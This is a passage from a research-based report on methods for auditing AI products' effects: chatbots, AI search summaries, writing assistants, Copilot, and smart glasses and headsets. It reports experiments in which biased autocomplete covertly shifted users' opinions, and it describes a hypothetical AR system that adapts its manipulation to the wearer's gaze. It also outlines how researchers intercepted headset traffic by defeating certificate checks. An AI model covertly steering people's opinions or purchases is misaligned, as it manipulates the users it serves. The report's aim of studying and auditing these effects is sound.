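| Evidence | If chatbots cause harm | If people at risk seek them out |
|---|---|---|
| Health records from before and after people start using a chatbot | Crises become more frequent after the start, compared with similar non-users | The rise in crises comes before the start |
| A random group gives up chatbots | The group fares better than the controls | No difference, or the group fares worse if chatbots were helping |
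| A company changes its model for everyone on one day | Crises among existing users change soon afterwards | No change among existing users |
| A random group gets a safer model first | Fewer crises in that group | The same number in both groups |

The French trial and Zhao's assigned AI use at random, which counts against explaining their results on ordinary loneliness only by who seeks chatbots out. The effects were small on average, and nobody has comparable evidence on delusions or suicide. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines disruptions to companion apps on several platforms. Users don't choose when a disruption happens, which helps separate its effect from their earlier mood. But grief at losing a companion does not show that having one was harmful.

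Releasing a safer model to some users before others would be the strongest test, and easier to defend ethically than giving people a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them. Two groups of 235,000 would together make up about one in 1,900 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Companies already release software in stages, so the main obstacle for outsiders is getting the results. It is still disputed how far EU law will entitle them to data on ordinary chats.

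Auditors would have to measure outcomes using data from outside the chat. If a new model ends dark conversations early, users will type fewer alarming messages, and the company's logs will show an improvement even if those users are no safer. With users' consent, auditors could link the logs to hospital records or follow-up surveys to check whether users were safer.

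## Auditing AI features inside search engines and office software

People choose to open a chatbot, but the woman who bought magnesium tablets did not choose the AI-written summary above her search results or the "worth a try" that her mail program offered. Companies add such features to tools that people already use, often through an update that reaches everyone, which leaves auditors without a natural comparison group. Hardly anyone avoids the feature, and those who do, for example by installing an extension that forces Google to show only web links, are not typical users. Comparing people before and after the update is also hard, because outsiders may not know when it happened.

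Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, measured how quickly a company can change what people see. They sent Google the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so changes in users' habits could not affect the results. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%. For queries about Covid, the worldwide share rose from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues link this increase to an order that Donald Trump signed on the first day of his second term, but two snapshots a year apart cannot show when the increase happened within that year or what caused it.

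Surveys are little help with a feature like Overviews, because people cannot report using AI if they don't know they have used it. Xu and colleagues note that Overviews reach more than 2 billion users, who may not realise that AI wrote the answer.

### Why 8% against 15% is not yet an effect

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, instead used browsing records from 900 American adults, which included 91,121 visits to Google results pages during March 2025. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without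 one.

Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that Overviews cause clicks to halve, because Google does not show Overviews at random. Aral and colleagues found that questions produced an Overview 60% of the time, compared with only 12% for searches for a particular website. People who ask a question may need only one fact, so they may click less often than people looking for a website even when no Overview appears.

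Suppose that 500 searches are questions and 500 are for particular websites, and that Overviews appear at those rates. Suppose also that people click after 5% of the questions and 20% of the other searches, whether or not they see an Overview. The click rates would be:

- **With an Overview:** (300 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.20) / 360 = 7.5%
- **Without one:** (200 × 0.05 + 440 × 0.20) / 640 = 15.3%

That is almost exactly the gap Pew found, although the Overviews in this example have no effect at all.

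The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. But "magnesium side effects" and "magnesium tablets pharmacy" look the same on all three query measures, though only the second suggests that someone wants to visit a shop.

Another weakness of the study is that the tracking software recorded the addresses of pages but not their contents, so the researchers loaded the results pages themselves on 10 and 11 April, between ten days and six weeks after the searches. An overview can appear for one search and not for an identical one, so some people probably saw a different page from the one the researchers saved. Random errors of this kind would make the difference between the two groups of pages look smaller.

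A staged launch can offer a better comparison. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a study that compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, which the American launch presumably did not affect. But something else could have changed English traffic at the same time. The cleanest design is to hide the summaries from a random group of people.

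### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment on Google's AI search features without Google's help. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people and removed every AI Overview for 374. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

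When the extension removed an Overview, it moved the other results up to close the gap. It also recorded that Google had meant to show an Overview. The researchers could therefore compare searches that triggered an Overview between the two groups, which Pew could not do.

| | Google triggered an Overview | Google did not trigger one |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews left in place | 0.38 clicks per search; 72% of searches without a click | 0.63 clicks; 50% without a click |
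| Overviews hidden | 0.61 clicks per search; 54% without a click | 0.66 clicks; 47% without a click |

The effect is the difference between the two rows in the first column. Overviews cut clicks to outside websites from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a drop of 38%. In a revised analysis, which Agarwal and Sen summarise for ProMarket, the drop is 39.8%. The second column is a check. It covers pages where the extension had nothing to hide, and clicks there hardly differed between the groups.

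The top row compares searches with and without an Overview on ordinary Google, which is the comparison Pew had to rely on. The gap is 40%, very close to the true effect. The different mix of searches therefore barely distorted the estimate of clicks in this sample, but nobody could have known that without the experiment.

The two studies differ much more in how often people clicked at all. Without an Overview, people clicked on something in half of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's study but on only 15% of the page visits in Pew's. Pew counted a click only if the address of the next page a person opened matched a result on the results page saved weeks later, so it probably missed many clicks.

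Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment. Across all searches, including those without an Overview, people made an average of 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews shown and 0.64 with them hidden, so Overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 19% overall. The researchers found no change in how often people searched, but this estimate is imprecise. People in the control group made an average of 98 searches, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of hiding Overviews runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more.

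The whole effect on clicks came from Overviews at the very top of the page, and those further down made no difference. Google decides where each Overview goes and may place it according to the question, so researchers would have to vary the position at random to find out whether moving Overviews down would restore traffic.

Websites can now opt out of Overviews, but *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) found no substantial withdrawal in the short run. The experiment suggests this may be because a site that opts out loses its citation, while its ordinary link may still appear below a summary written from other sites.

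### Do searchers lose anything?

Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at an average of 4.0 out of 5. More than 95% of people in each group had noticed no change or were unsure.

The result is good evidence that people did not miss the summaries, but weaker evidence that the summaries were useless. A summary could save someone ten seconds or give her the wrong dose of magnesium without changing her overall opinion of Google. The experiment did not test whether people found correct answers. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed. When the model was right, people were about as accurate as they were with ordinary search, but they relied on it too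 much when it was wrong.

Evidence on the quality of the sources is mixed. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources than traditional search did. Xu and colleagues tested trending queries in spring 2026 and found that the sites cited in Overviews were more credible than the other first-page results. The two teams used different queries in different years, so both could be right.

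People are also poor judges of how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they trusted the reviews more than the summaries. Yet the summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked it first.

The AI Mode group rated their satisfaction with Google at only 2.9, and many uninstalled the extension or installed another to bypass it. Those who stayed clicked on outside websites 0.36 times per search, less often than people with ordinary Overviews. But those who stayed were probably the people who minded AI Mode least, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for everyone assigned to it.

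### The Washington Post's test of its own search

A company can run such a test on far more people, without an extension or recruitment. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The Post assigned readers to a group when they first searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles.

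Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each reader opened about 6% more articles overall (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews had no detectable effect on how often people searched, and websites lost clicks. This difference matters to publishers because a second search on the Post's site gives the Post another chance to offer an article, while a second search on Google may only keep the person on Google.

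The main findings concern whether AI answers leave readers with less in common. Lee and colleagues sorted articles into 58 topics and called the 14 most widely read "shared information". They report that AI answers raised consumption of shared information by 69%, and that readers' attention also spread over a wider range of topics.

Both findings depend on counting an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen. By that measure, shared information reached 55.4% of readers with AI answers and 36.9% of the control group. If only opened articles count, the figure for readers with AI answers falls to 35.1%, slightly below the control group's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show how much of an answer anyone read or understood.

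The measure of variety has a similar problem. The researchers gave each answer the average topics of the articles it cited, rather than classifying the answer's text. An answer that cites five articles on different subjects therefore looks varied even if its text covers only one of them. When the researchers counted only the articles that readers opened, they found no significant change in how concentrated each reader's consumption was.

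The random assignment was also imperfect. The Post assigned browser cookies, not people, so someone who read the paper on a phone and a laptop could have ended up in both groups. The share of readers given AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly more before their first search than chance would explain. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

The larger limitation is that the academics had no part in designing or running the test. The Post never asked readers what they had learned or whether they trusted the answers, so the academics could not analyse either. Their contract reasonably limits the Post's review of the paper to identifying proprietary information, but it also bars the academics from sharing individual records with anyone who wants to check the analysis. Outsiders also cannot tell how many unpublished tests a publisher has run.

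### Biased autocomplete

An AI Overview appears separately from the other search results, whereas an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of the writer's own sentence when she accepts it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues, reports two experiments that tested whether such suggestions can also change the writer's opinion.

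In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, which let the researchers separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of learning new arguments.

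On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), the people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. This comparison is less secure than the main one because membership in this group was not randomly assigned. But people who opposed testing were probably more likely to reject suggestions that favoured it, which would make the shift harder to find.

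The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task. The opinions of people who wrote with the biased assistant, now based on GPT-4, moved towards its position, while the control group's did not.

About three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

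Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find the mechanism, so nobody knows for certain why the warnings failed. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. In either case, knowing that the assistant is biased would not undo the effect of having written the essay.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging a suggestion before they had finished their own thought, and then developed the idea it contained. They still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text. Topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the essays, even after the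 researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this link may reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, which based its suggestions on what they had already typed.

Warnings do sometimes work. In the experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants made medical decisions with a biased AI. Stressing the risk of error made them less likely to follow its wrong suggestions or to pick up its bias. A warned person can check whether a medical recommendation is right, but can't check an argument for the death penalty in the same way.

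These results may not carry over to Gmail or Word. The researchers planted the bias and built the writing program themselves, and its suggestions were far longer than a phrase like "worth a try". They measured attitudes soon after the task, so the shift may fade within days or grow with daily use. The experiments did not measure votes, though Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election.

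To audit a commercial product, an auditor would also need to feed it the same half-written drafts many times and count how often its suggestions favoured each side. If the suggestions leaned one way, she could then switch them off for a random half of a group of consenting users and compare the two halves' opinions some weeks later.

An auditor would also want to know how much of the AI's language ends up in people's writing. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried measuring the overlap between a suggestion and the final text. Two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway, so they also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it. Among their 47 participants, those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts more similar to it. The method works only if someone has kept the suggestion, so in ordinary use an auditor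 would have to record it when it appears.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot at work

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. When Microsoft launched it, companies could buy only a few licences, so workers without a licence provided a comparison group, which built-in features usually lack. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues persuaded 66 companies to distribute some of their licences by lottery among 7,137 workers, and followed the workers for six months (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025).

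Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence reduced this by 1.3 hours, or 11% (the intention-to-treat effect). For regular users, who opened Copilot in more than half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours.

The larger figure, 3.6 hours, assumes that occasional users saved no time. The researchers in effect divided the average saving by the share of workers whom the licence turned into regular users, about 36%. If occasional users saved some time, 3.6 hours is too high. Another version of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* counts everyone who used the tool in the second half of the experiment, 80% of those with a licence, and puts the saving at two hours. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't need this kind of assumption, so it is safer for an employer deciding whether to buy licences.

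Workers replied to about as many emails as before. They spent no less time in meetings and completed no more documents, though they finished documents written with colleagues sooner. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed the habits they could change alone, while changing meetings requires everyone to agree. For half of the workers, fewer than 12% of their closest colleagues had Copilot. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving the tool to one person in a team, while most employers will want to know the effect of giving it to the whole team.

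### Who holds the logs

These results come from records that Microsoft already collects about how people use its software. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time. The company reviewed the paper for privacy concerns, but Dillon and colleagues say that they had full discretion over the results.

An independent team would need permission from both Microsoft, which has the logs, and the employer, which decides who gets a licence and whether researchers may study its staff. An employee who wanted to help could hardly donate her work emails, which contain company business and colleagues' messages, or install a research extension on a computer her employer manages.

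Employers' choices also determine which workers the results describe. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, explains that Microsoft invited only very large companies. Most of them kept their highest-priority workers out of the lottery because entrants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. The share of licence holders who used Copilot in a given week ranged from 9% at one company to 75% at another, so the average may not describe any single workplace well. Companies that expect embarrassing results can also decline to take part.

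Even when an employer agrees to a study, the study may still rely on what staff say. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 employees in 12 departments for three months, and Microsoft acknowledges that the findings reflect self-reported experiences. METR's first experiment showed that such reports are weak evidence of time saved.

To protect privacy, Dillon and colleagues had no access to what people wrote. They could measure the hours spent on email, but they could not tell whether the replies were correct or polite, or whether a summary had left out the most important point. They also could not tell whether managers who read summaries judge proposals less carefully, or whether trainees who never draft difficult emails learn to write them.

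To measure skill, researchers could switch the assistant off after six months and give both groups the same badly argued proposal to assess and the same angry customer to answer. Markers who don't know who had Copilot would then grade the results. The employer would have to give up some working hours and agree to the study before handing out licences to everyone. Once all its staff have the assistant, creating a comparison group means taking it away from people who rely on it, and some of METR's developers refused to take part on those terms.

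## Auditing headsets and smart glasses

An auditor can at least read the document an AI office assistant worked on afterwards. But when the woman in the pharmacy asked her smart glasses to compare two labels, the answer depended on what the camera captured, and she heard it with the bottles in front of her.

A virtual reality headset replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. A mixed reality headset, such as Apple's Vision Pro, films the room and draws virtual objects into the picture. Smart glasses have ordinary lenses, and some models have no display. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, for example, have a camera, five microphones and two speakers, so their AI can change only what the wearer hears.

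Headsets and smart glasses sense far more than a phone or laptop. *VPVET* (Zhan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Quest Pro headset has 16 cameras. It also cites a study that identified individuals among more than 50,000 people with over 90% accuracy, using 100 seconds of movement data. *Reading Recognition in the Wild* (2025) warns that eye movements can reveal "intentions, interests, and even emotional states".

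A screenshot captures little of how a headset or smart glasses affect the wearer. It may show a virtual warning sign, but not whether the wearer looked at it or changed course because of it. Glasses without a display have no screen to capture, and a text log of their answers leaves out what the wearer was looking at, such as a store shelf.

### Reading a headset's traffic

Most audits of these devices have asked what data leaves them. The early model is the work of Trimananda, Le and colleagues (2021), in *OVRSEEN*, who tested popular apps on Meta's Quest 2 headset as follows:

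1. They installed a program on the headset that intercepts all internet traffic and notes which app sent it.
2. They got round the encryption. Apps normally reject an interceptor's certificate, so the researchers repackaged each app with a tool that makes its certificate check always succeed. Most of the apps were built with the game engines Unity and Unreal, which have their own checks, and the researchers had to locate these in the compiled code.
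3. They used each app by hand for seven minutes, partly exploring menus and partly playing.
4. They reduced the traffic to "data flows", each consisting of an app, a type of data and a destination. The 140 apps they could decrypt produced 1,135 flows and 21 types of data.
5. Language software extracted from each privacy policy what the app says it collects and who receives it.
6. They matched every flow to a statement in the policy, if there was one.

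About 70% of the data flows were missing from the app's privacy policy or inconsistent with it, and 38 apps had no policy. Some 58 apps sent third parties data from the headset's sensors, such as movements or the size of the play area.

The 70% figure counts only the apps' own privacy policies. When the researchers also counted the policies of the headset's maker and of the other companies receiving data, 74% of flows were consistent with them. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent violations were therefore disclosed somewhere, though a player would have had to work out which companies were involved and read all their policies. Seven minutes of use is also too short to reveal every flow.

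Zhan and colleagues automated policy checks on a larger scale. They listed 11,923 apps from ten platforms but found only 3,521 valid privacy policies. They also obtained the program files of 1,096 apps, and 78.0% of the apps they tested behaved inconsistently with their policies. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% from 2021, which is a share of data flows rather than apps.

A company can pass a consistency check by writing a policy that claims more data than its app needs. The policy for the airline Emirates' virtual reality app covers medical conditions and religion, which a tour of an aircraft has little need for. Zhan and colleagues therefore also checked for excessive claims, and found them for 85.1% of apps.

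### Taking apart a pair of AI glasses

In September 2026 Hamburg's data protection authority published a 53-page audit of the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which PPC Land (2026) describes. Its investigators took the glasses apart but could not read the memory chip. They also intercepted the traffic of the phone app that runs the glasses, but most of it was encrypted. The one channel they could read carried diagnostic data, such as the phone's model and a permanent identifier.

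The investigators learned more from the files stored on the phone. A log recorded each voice command as it passed through stages such as "LISTENING" and "PROCESSING", along with the text the AI read out. A database had tables with names like "face_group", but these were empty, and they could not confirm that the glasses recognised anyone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and WIRED had reported in June that face recognition software was present and could be triggered by hand. Meta changed the software later that month. PPC Land thinks the two findings differ because the investigators tested a different version. If so, audits of glasses can go out of date as quickly as audits of feeds, and regulators would have to repeat them after major updates.

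All these audits examine data collection rather than effects on users. They could show that the glasses sent a picture of the pharmacy shelf to Meta, but not whether the reply led the user to buy a bottle of magnesium. Politicians have also mostly asked about privacy. In October 2026 two US senators wrote to Meta that the glasses were "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders", as Mangalam (2026) reports in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*.

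Surveys don't provide the missing evidence of effects on users. Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, asked 1,036 people in Germany about AI assistants in headsets. Participants worried most about location data, but they were responding to a written description, and only 96 of them currently used such devices.

### Can people tell what is real?

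Experiments on perception come closer to measuring effects. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 26 people use a Vision Pro and told them they were evaluating apps that help with everyday tasks. Each app had a hidden trick, and every participant did all four tasks.

| Task | What the app did | Result among 26 people |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Added three virtual copies of real blocks; touching one started a video ad | 22 mistook a copy for a real block at least once |
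| Tidying a desk | Disguised a bin as a flower pot, a cup as a pen holder and a tray as a fruit basket | 22 gave up on the step that needed the bin, 17 on the cup, 7 on the tray |
| Choosing products | Drew an attractive design on the dearer of two identical items and an off-putting one on the cheaper | The designs influenced 22 or 23 people, depending on the product |
| Walking a route | Put a virtual warning sign, table and stack of boxes in the way | 23 walked around at least one, though only 3 thought they were real |

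The walking task has the most useful result for auditors. Twenty people knew that the obstacles were virtual and avoided them anyway, some because a virtual object might hide a real one. A study that only asked people whether they could identify the virtual obstacles would have missed most of the effect on behaviour.

The experiment had no control group. Wang and colleagues argue that the baselines are obvious because nobody detours around empty floor and people choose each of two identical products about half the time. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second is doubtful because one T-shirt cost more, and shoppers would probably take the cheaper of two identical shirts. The researchers also counted people as influenced if the design drove their choice in either direction. By that measure, the T-shirt logos influenced 22 people, though a printed logo might have swayed them just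 as much. Of the 22, 19 preferred the more expensive shirt with the Nike logo and 3 did not.

The study was small, so although 85% of participants mistook a virtual block for a real one, the rate in a larger group of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. The participants came from a university mailing list, and most had little experience with headsets, so more experienced users might be harder to fool. But the result fits earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite. In one study, a fifth of participants sat down on virtual chairs without checking them. In another, none of the 20 participants spontaneously noticed when researchers secretly replaced the live view of a room with a computer reconstruction.

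Because the researchers designed all the tricks in advance, the experiment shows what a malicious app could do to people, not what a commercial AI assistant does to its users.

### The predicted feedback loop

The most serious warning about AI glasses concerns devices that watch how a person reacts and adjust to her. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. An AI system pursuing a sponsor's goal could similarly try to influence a person, detect her reaction, adjust its tactics, and try again.

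Rosenberg imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is thinking of buying a car. While he is looking away, his glasses add a lifelike couple at the next table. The couple chat about a car they have just bought, and he thinks he is overhearing other customers. When his eyes show interest in the engine, the couple talk more about performance, and when his attention drifts during talk of the sound system, they drop the subject.

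This is a prediction. Studies support parts of it, but mostly on separate devices:

| Step | What studies have shown | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Virtual objects changed what people did in Wang's tasks, and chatbots on ordinary screens shifted political opinions | How much a commercial assistant on glasses influences its wearer |
| Detect the reaction | Glasses can tell from eye movements that someone is reading | Whether they can tell a persuaded wearer from one who is merely paying attention |
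| Adjust | Chatbots fit each reply to what the user has just written | Whether adjusting to gaze or facial expression persuades people better |
| Repeat towards a goal | Social media feeds adapt to what people click | Whether the complete loop works on a headset, and how well |

Today's products also lack some of the parts needed for this. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses can't display a virtual couple in a coffeehouse or track the wearer's eyes. Headsets can do more, but few people wear them in places like coffeehouses. A slower feedback loop seems closer to happening. PPC Land reports that Meta said it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising from December 2025, so a question asked through glasses could affect an Instagram ad the next day.

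Researchers could test the adjusting step without waiting for such a product. They would build a persuasive assistant that responds to gaze and randomly split consenting participants into two groups. The assistant would respond to each person's own eye movements in the first group and to a recording of somebody else's in the second, much as Lam's team swapped people's ads. Both groups would get equally varied arguments. If opinions moved further in the first group, the cause would be the assistant's reactions to the wearer.

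Rosenberg wants regulators to ban real-time loops that AI systems use to become more persuasive. But a helpful assistant also senses, adjusts and repeats when it rephrases an explanation because the wearer looks puzzled. The two systems differ in their goals, which an outsider can't determine from the device's traffic.

### A record that an auditor can replay

To audit effects, researchers first need a record of the scene. It should contain what the camera recorded, what the wearer said and heard, any virtual objects and their positions, and the time of each event. Gaze data would help where the device collects it. An auditor could then repeat the wearer's question as she would a chatbot prompt, but she couldn't repeat what happened afterward, because it depended on the first answer.

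Ray-Ban Meta glasses already leave a good part of such a record on the phone. *Seeing the Evidence* (Panta, Alsmadi and Baggili, 2026) reports finding questions, AI replies, photos, movement data, the locations of videos, and entries linking questions about the surroundings to particular captures. But the researchers had to unlock the phone's protected storage to get most of it. An ordinary backup gave them a 47-byte file, and without special access they recovered only photos and videos. Few participants would let a researcher unlock their phone like this.

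Donation is more practical because users can export their AI conversations from Meta. The Hamburg investigators did this with their own test account. They also found that deleting a chat leaves its questions in a separate voice log, so researchers should check whether an export includes questions that the donor thinks she has deleted.

### Withholding the AI at random

The second requirement is a comparison group whose devices work normally except for the AI. On Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a user setting may be enough to create one. In 2025 Meta told customers that the AI could use the camera unless they turned off "Hey Meta", the phrase that wakes the assistant, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). Researchers could recruit owners and pay a random half to turn off "Hey Meta" for a month, as Gauthier's team paid people to change their feed on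 X. Donated logs would show who had complied. As on X, turning the feature off may not simply reverse the effect of turning it on.

Researchers can get finer control by supplying the AI themselves. For *VisionClaw* (2026), a team ran its own assistant on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, had each participant try three versions of the system, and recorded how long tasks took and whether people completed them. Such a team could also withhold some answers at random or make the assistant recommend a different product. Because the team would be auditing its own assistant, the results would apply to Meta's only if the two gave similar answers.

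### Protecting the people nearby

Glasses worn in the pharmacy can record other customers, who have not agreed to the study. The Hamburg authority holds that wearers, as well as Meta, are legally responsible for recording other people. Researchers who hand out glasses should expect to share that responsibility.

Bystanders cannot rely on the small light that signals recording. Investigators found it practically invisible in direct sunlight, and on the second-generation glasses it stays off when the wearer only asks the AI about her surroundings. However, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency considers the light clearly recognisable. To help settle this, researchers could have wearers record consenting volunteers at several distances, indoors and out, and count how many notice the light.

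Blurring faces before anyone sees the footage helps, but the blurring needs testing too. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists "redaction recall" among the outcomes worth measuring, which here would be the share of faces the software catches. If 100 participants each pass 200 people a day for two weeks, software that catches 99% of the faces would still miss 2,800 of the 280,000. People who label the footage can also see things nobody meant to share. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, describes a lawsuit that followed reports that workers labelling footage from Meta's glasses had seen people undressing.

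Collecting less data is safer, but it may leave out what the auditor needs. The software in *Reading Recognition in the Wild* can detect reading from eye movements alone, without any camera image. It could record that the woman read something in the pharmacy, but not which label.

A staged shop would avoid much of the problem, because everyone in it could consent. Researchers would give participants money to spend, switch the assistant on for a random half, and have everyone choose between two brands of magnesium. If half the people without the assistant chose the more expensive brand, researchers would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% among those with it. The study would be much larger than any of the perception experiments described here, and it would cover only one purchase by people who knew researchers were watching.

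## Finding which product caused an effect when people use many

A staged shop could show how the glasses affected a shopper's choice of magnesium. But the woman had used four other products before she reached her real pharmacy. An auditor trying to find out which of the five led her to buy the bottle faces four obstacles. People switch to another product when one changes, products pass material to each other, several products may run on the same model, and one person's exposure can affect somebody else.

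### When people switch to something else

The largest experiment on quitting social media, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem of switching. As part of Meta's joint project with academics, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

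After the election, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Quitting Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the 61 outcomes the researchers tested.

Some participants also let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones. People who quit Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, such as Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Northeastern Global News. People who quit Facebook gained only about nine minutes a day offline.

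The 0.041 figure therefore measures the effect of replacing Instagram with other apps, not of using less social media. If TikTok made people exactly as unhappy as Instagram does and they switched from one to the other, the experiment would find no effect even though both apps were harming them.

The 0.041 figure may still be useful to someone thinking of deleting Instagram, since she would probably switch to other apps too. A regulator considering rules for all such apps needs to know what happens when people can't switch. To measure that, researchers have to restrict the alternatives as well, as Zhao's team did when it blocked 36 AI sites instead of only ChatGPT.

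### When products feed each other or share a model

If the woman copies the chatbot's answer about magnesium into a post, her followers read unlabeled chatbot text in their social media feeds. A feed experiment would count any effect of that text as an effect of the feed. In another study, a follower assigned to the "no chatbot" group would still read the chatbot's answer. AI search tools also draw on Reddit posts, so social media content reaches their users too.

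CFG describes a much more serious case from Spain. People copied clothed photographs of more than twenty girls aged 11 to 17 from their Instagram profiles, used an app to turn them into fake nudes, and spread the results on social media. The abuse depended on the people who did it, but also on Instagram, the app and the platforms where the images were shared. An auditor could describe what each product contributed, but could not sensibly attribute a specific percentage of the harm to any one of them.

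It is also harder to identify the cause when products share a model, because one update can change several of them at once. X offers Grok as a chatbot and also uses it in ranking posts. If X updates Grok and users' opinions start to shift the next day, the cause could be the chatbot, the feed or both. Products from different companies can share a model too, because OpenAI and its competitors sell access to theirs.

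A shared model can also make one mistake look like two independent findings. Google's chatbot and its AI Overviews both run on versions of Gemini, so someone who checks one against the other may get the same wrong dose of magnesium twice. Auditors can sometimes separate the effects of such products if the company updates them at different times. If the chatbot gets a new model a month before the other product does, auditors can use that month to measure the effect of changing the chatbot alone. They would need to know which version each product was running on each date.

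### When one person's treatment reaches another

A study might show AI summaries to a woman and hide them from her friend. The woman reads a summary, buys a bottle of magnesium and emails her friend, who buys one too. The study finds no effect because each of them bought one bottle, although the summary led to both sales.

An experiment can also misestimate the effect of changing a product for everyone, because users affect one another. Suppose a new ranking makes a person 0.12 SD less hostile to the other party. If all her friends had the new ranking too, they would post less hostile material, which would reduce her hostility by another 0.04 SD. Changing the ranking for everyone would therefore reduce hostility by 0.16 SD, but an experiment on a few thousand strangers would measure only the 0.12 SD, because almost none of the participants' friends would be in it.

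Stray and colleagues expect the rankings they tested to have an additional effect of this kind, because less polarised people share less polarising posts, but they acknowledge that their design cannot measure it. Allcott and colleagues likewise warn that the effects of quitting could differ if many people quit at once. Those effects could be larger or smaller. Someone who leaves alone may lose touch with friends who stay. Friends who leave together can keep in touch elsewhere, but they might all miss the same useful information.

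It would also help to assign whole communities to the same condition, as a test of how feeds change what people post would require. But this takes a larger sample, because people in the same group tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With groups of *m* people whose outcomes correlate at *r*, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, that factor is 1.98, or nearly twice as many people.

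### Two products and four groups

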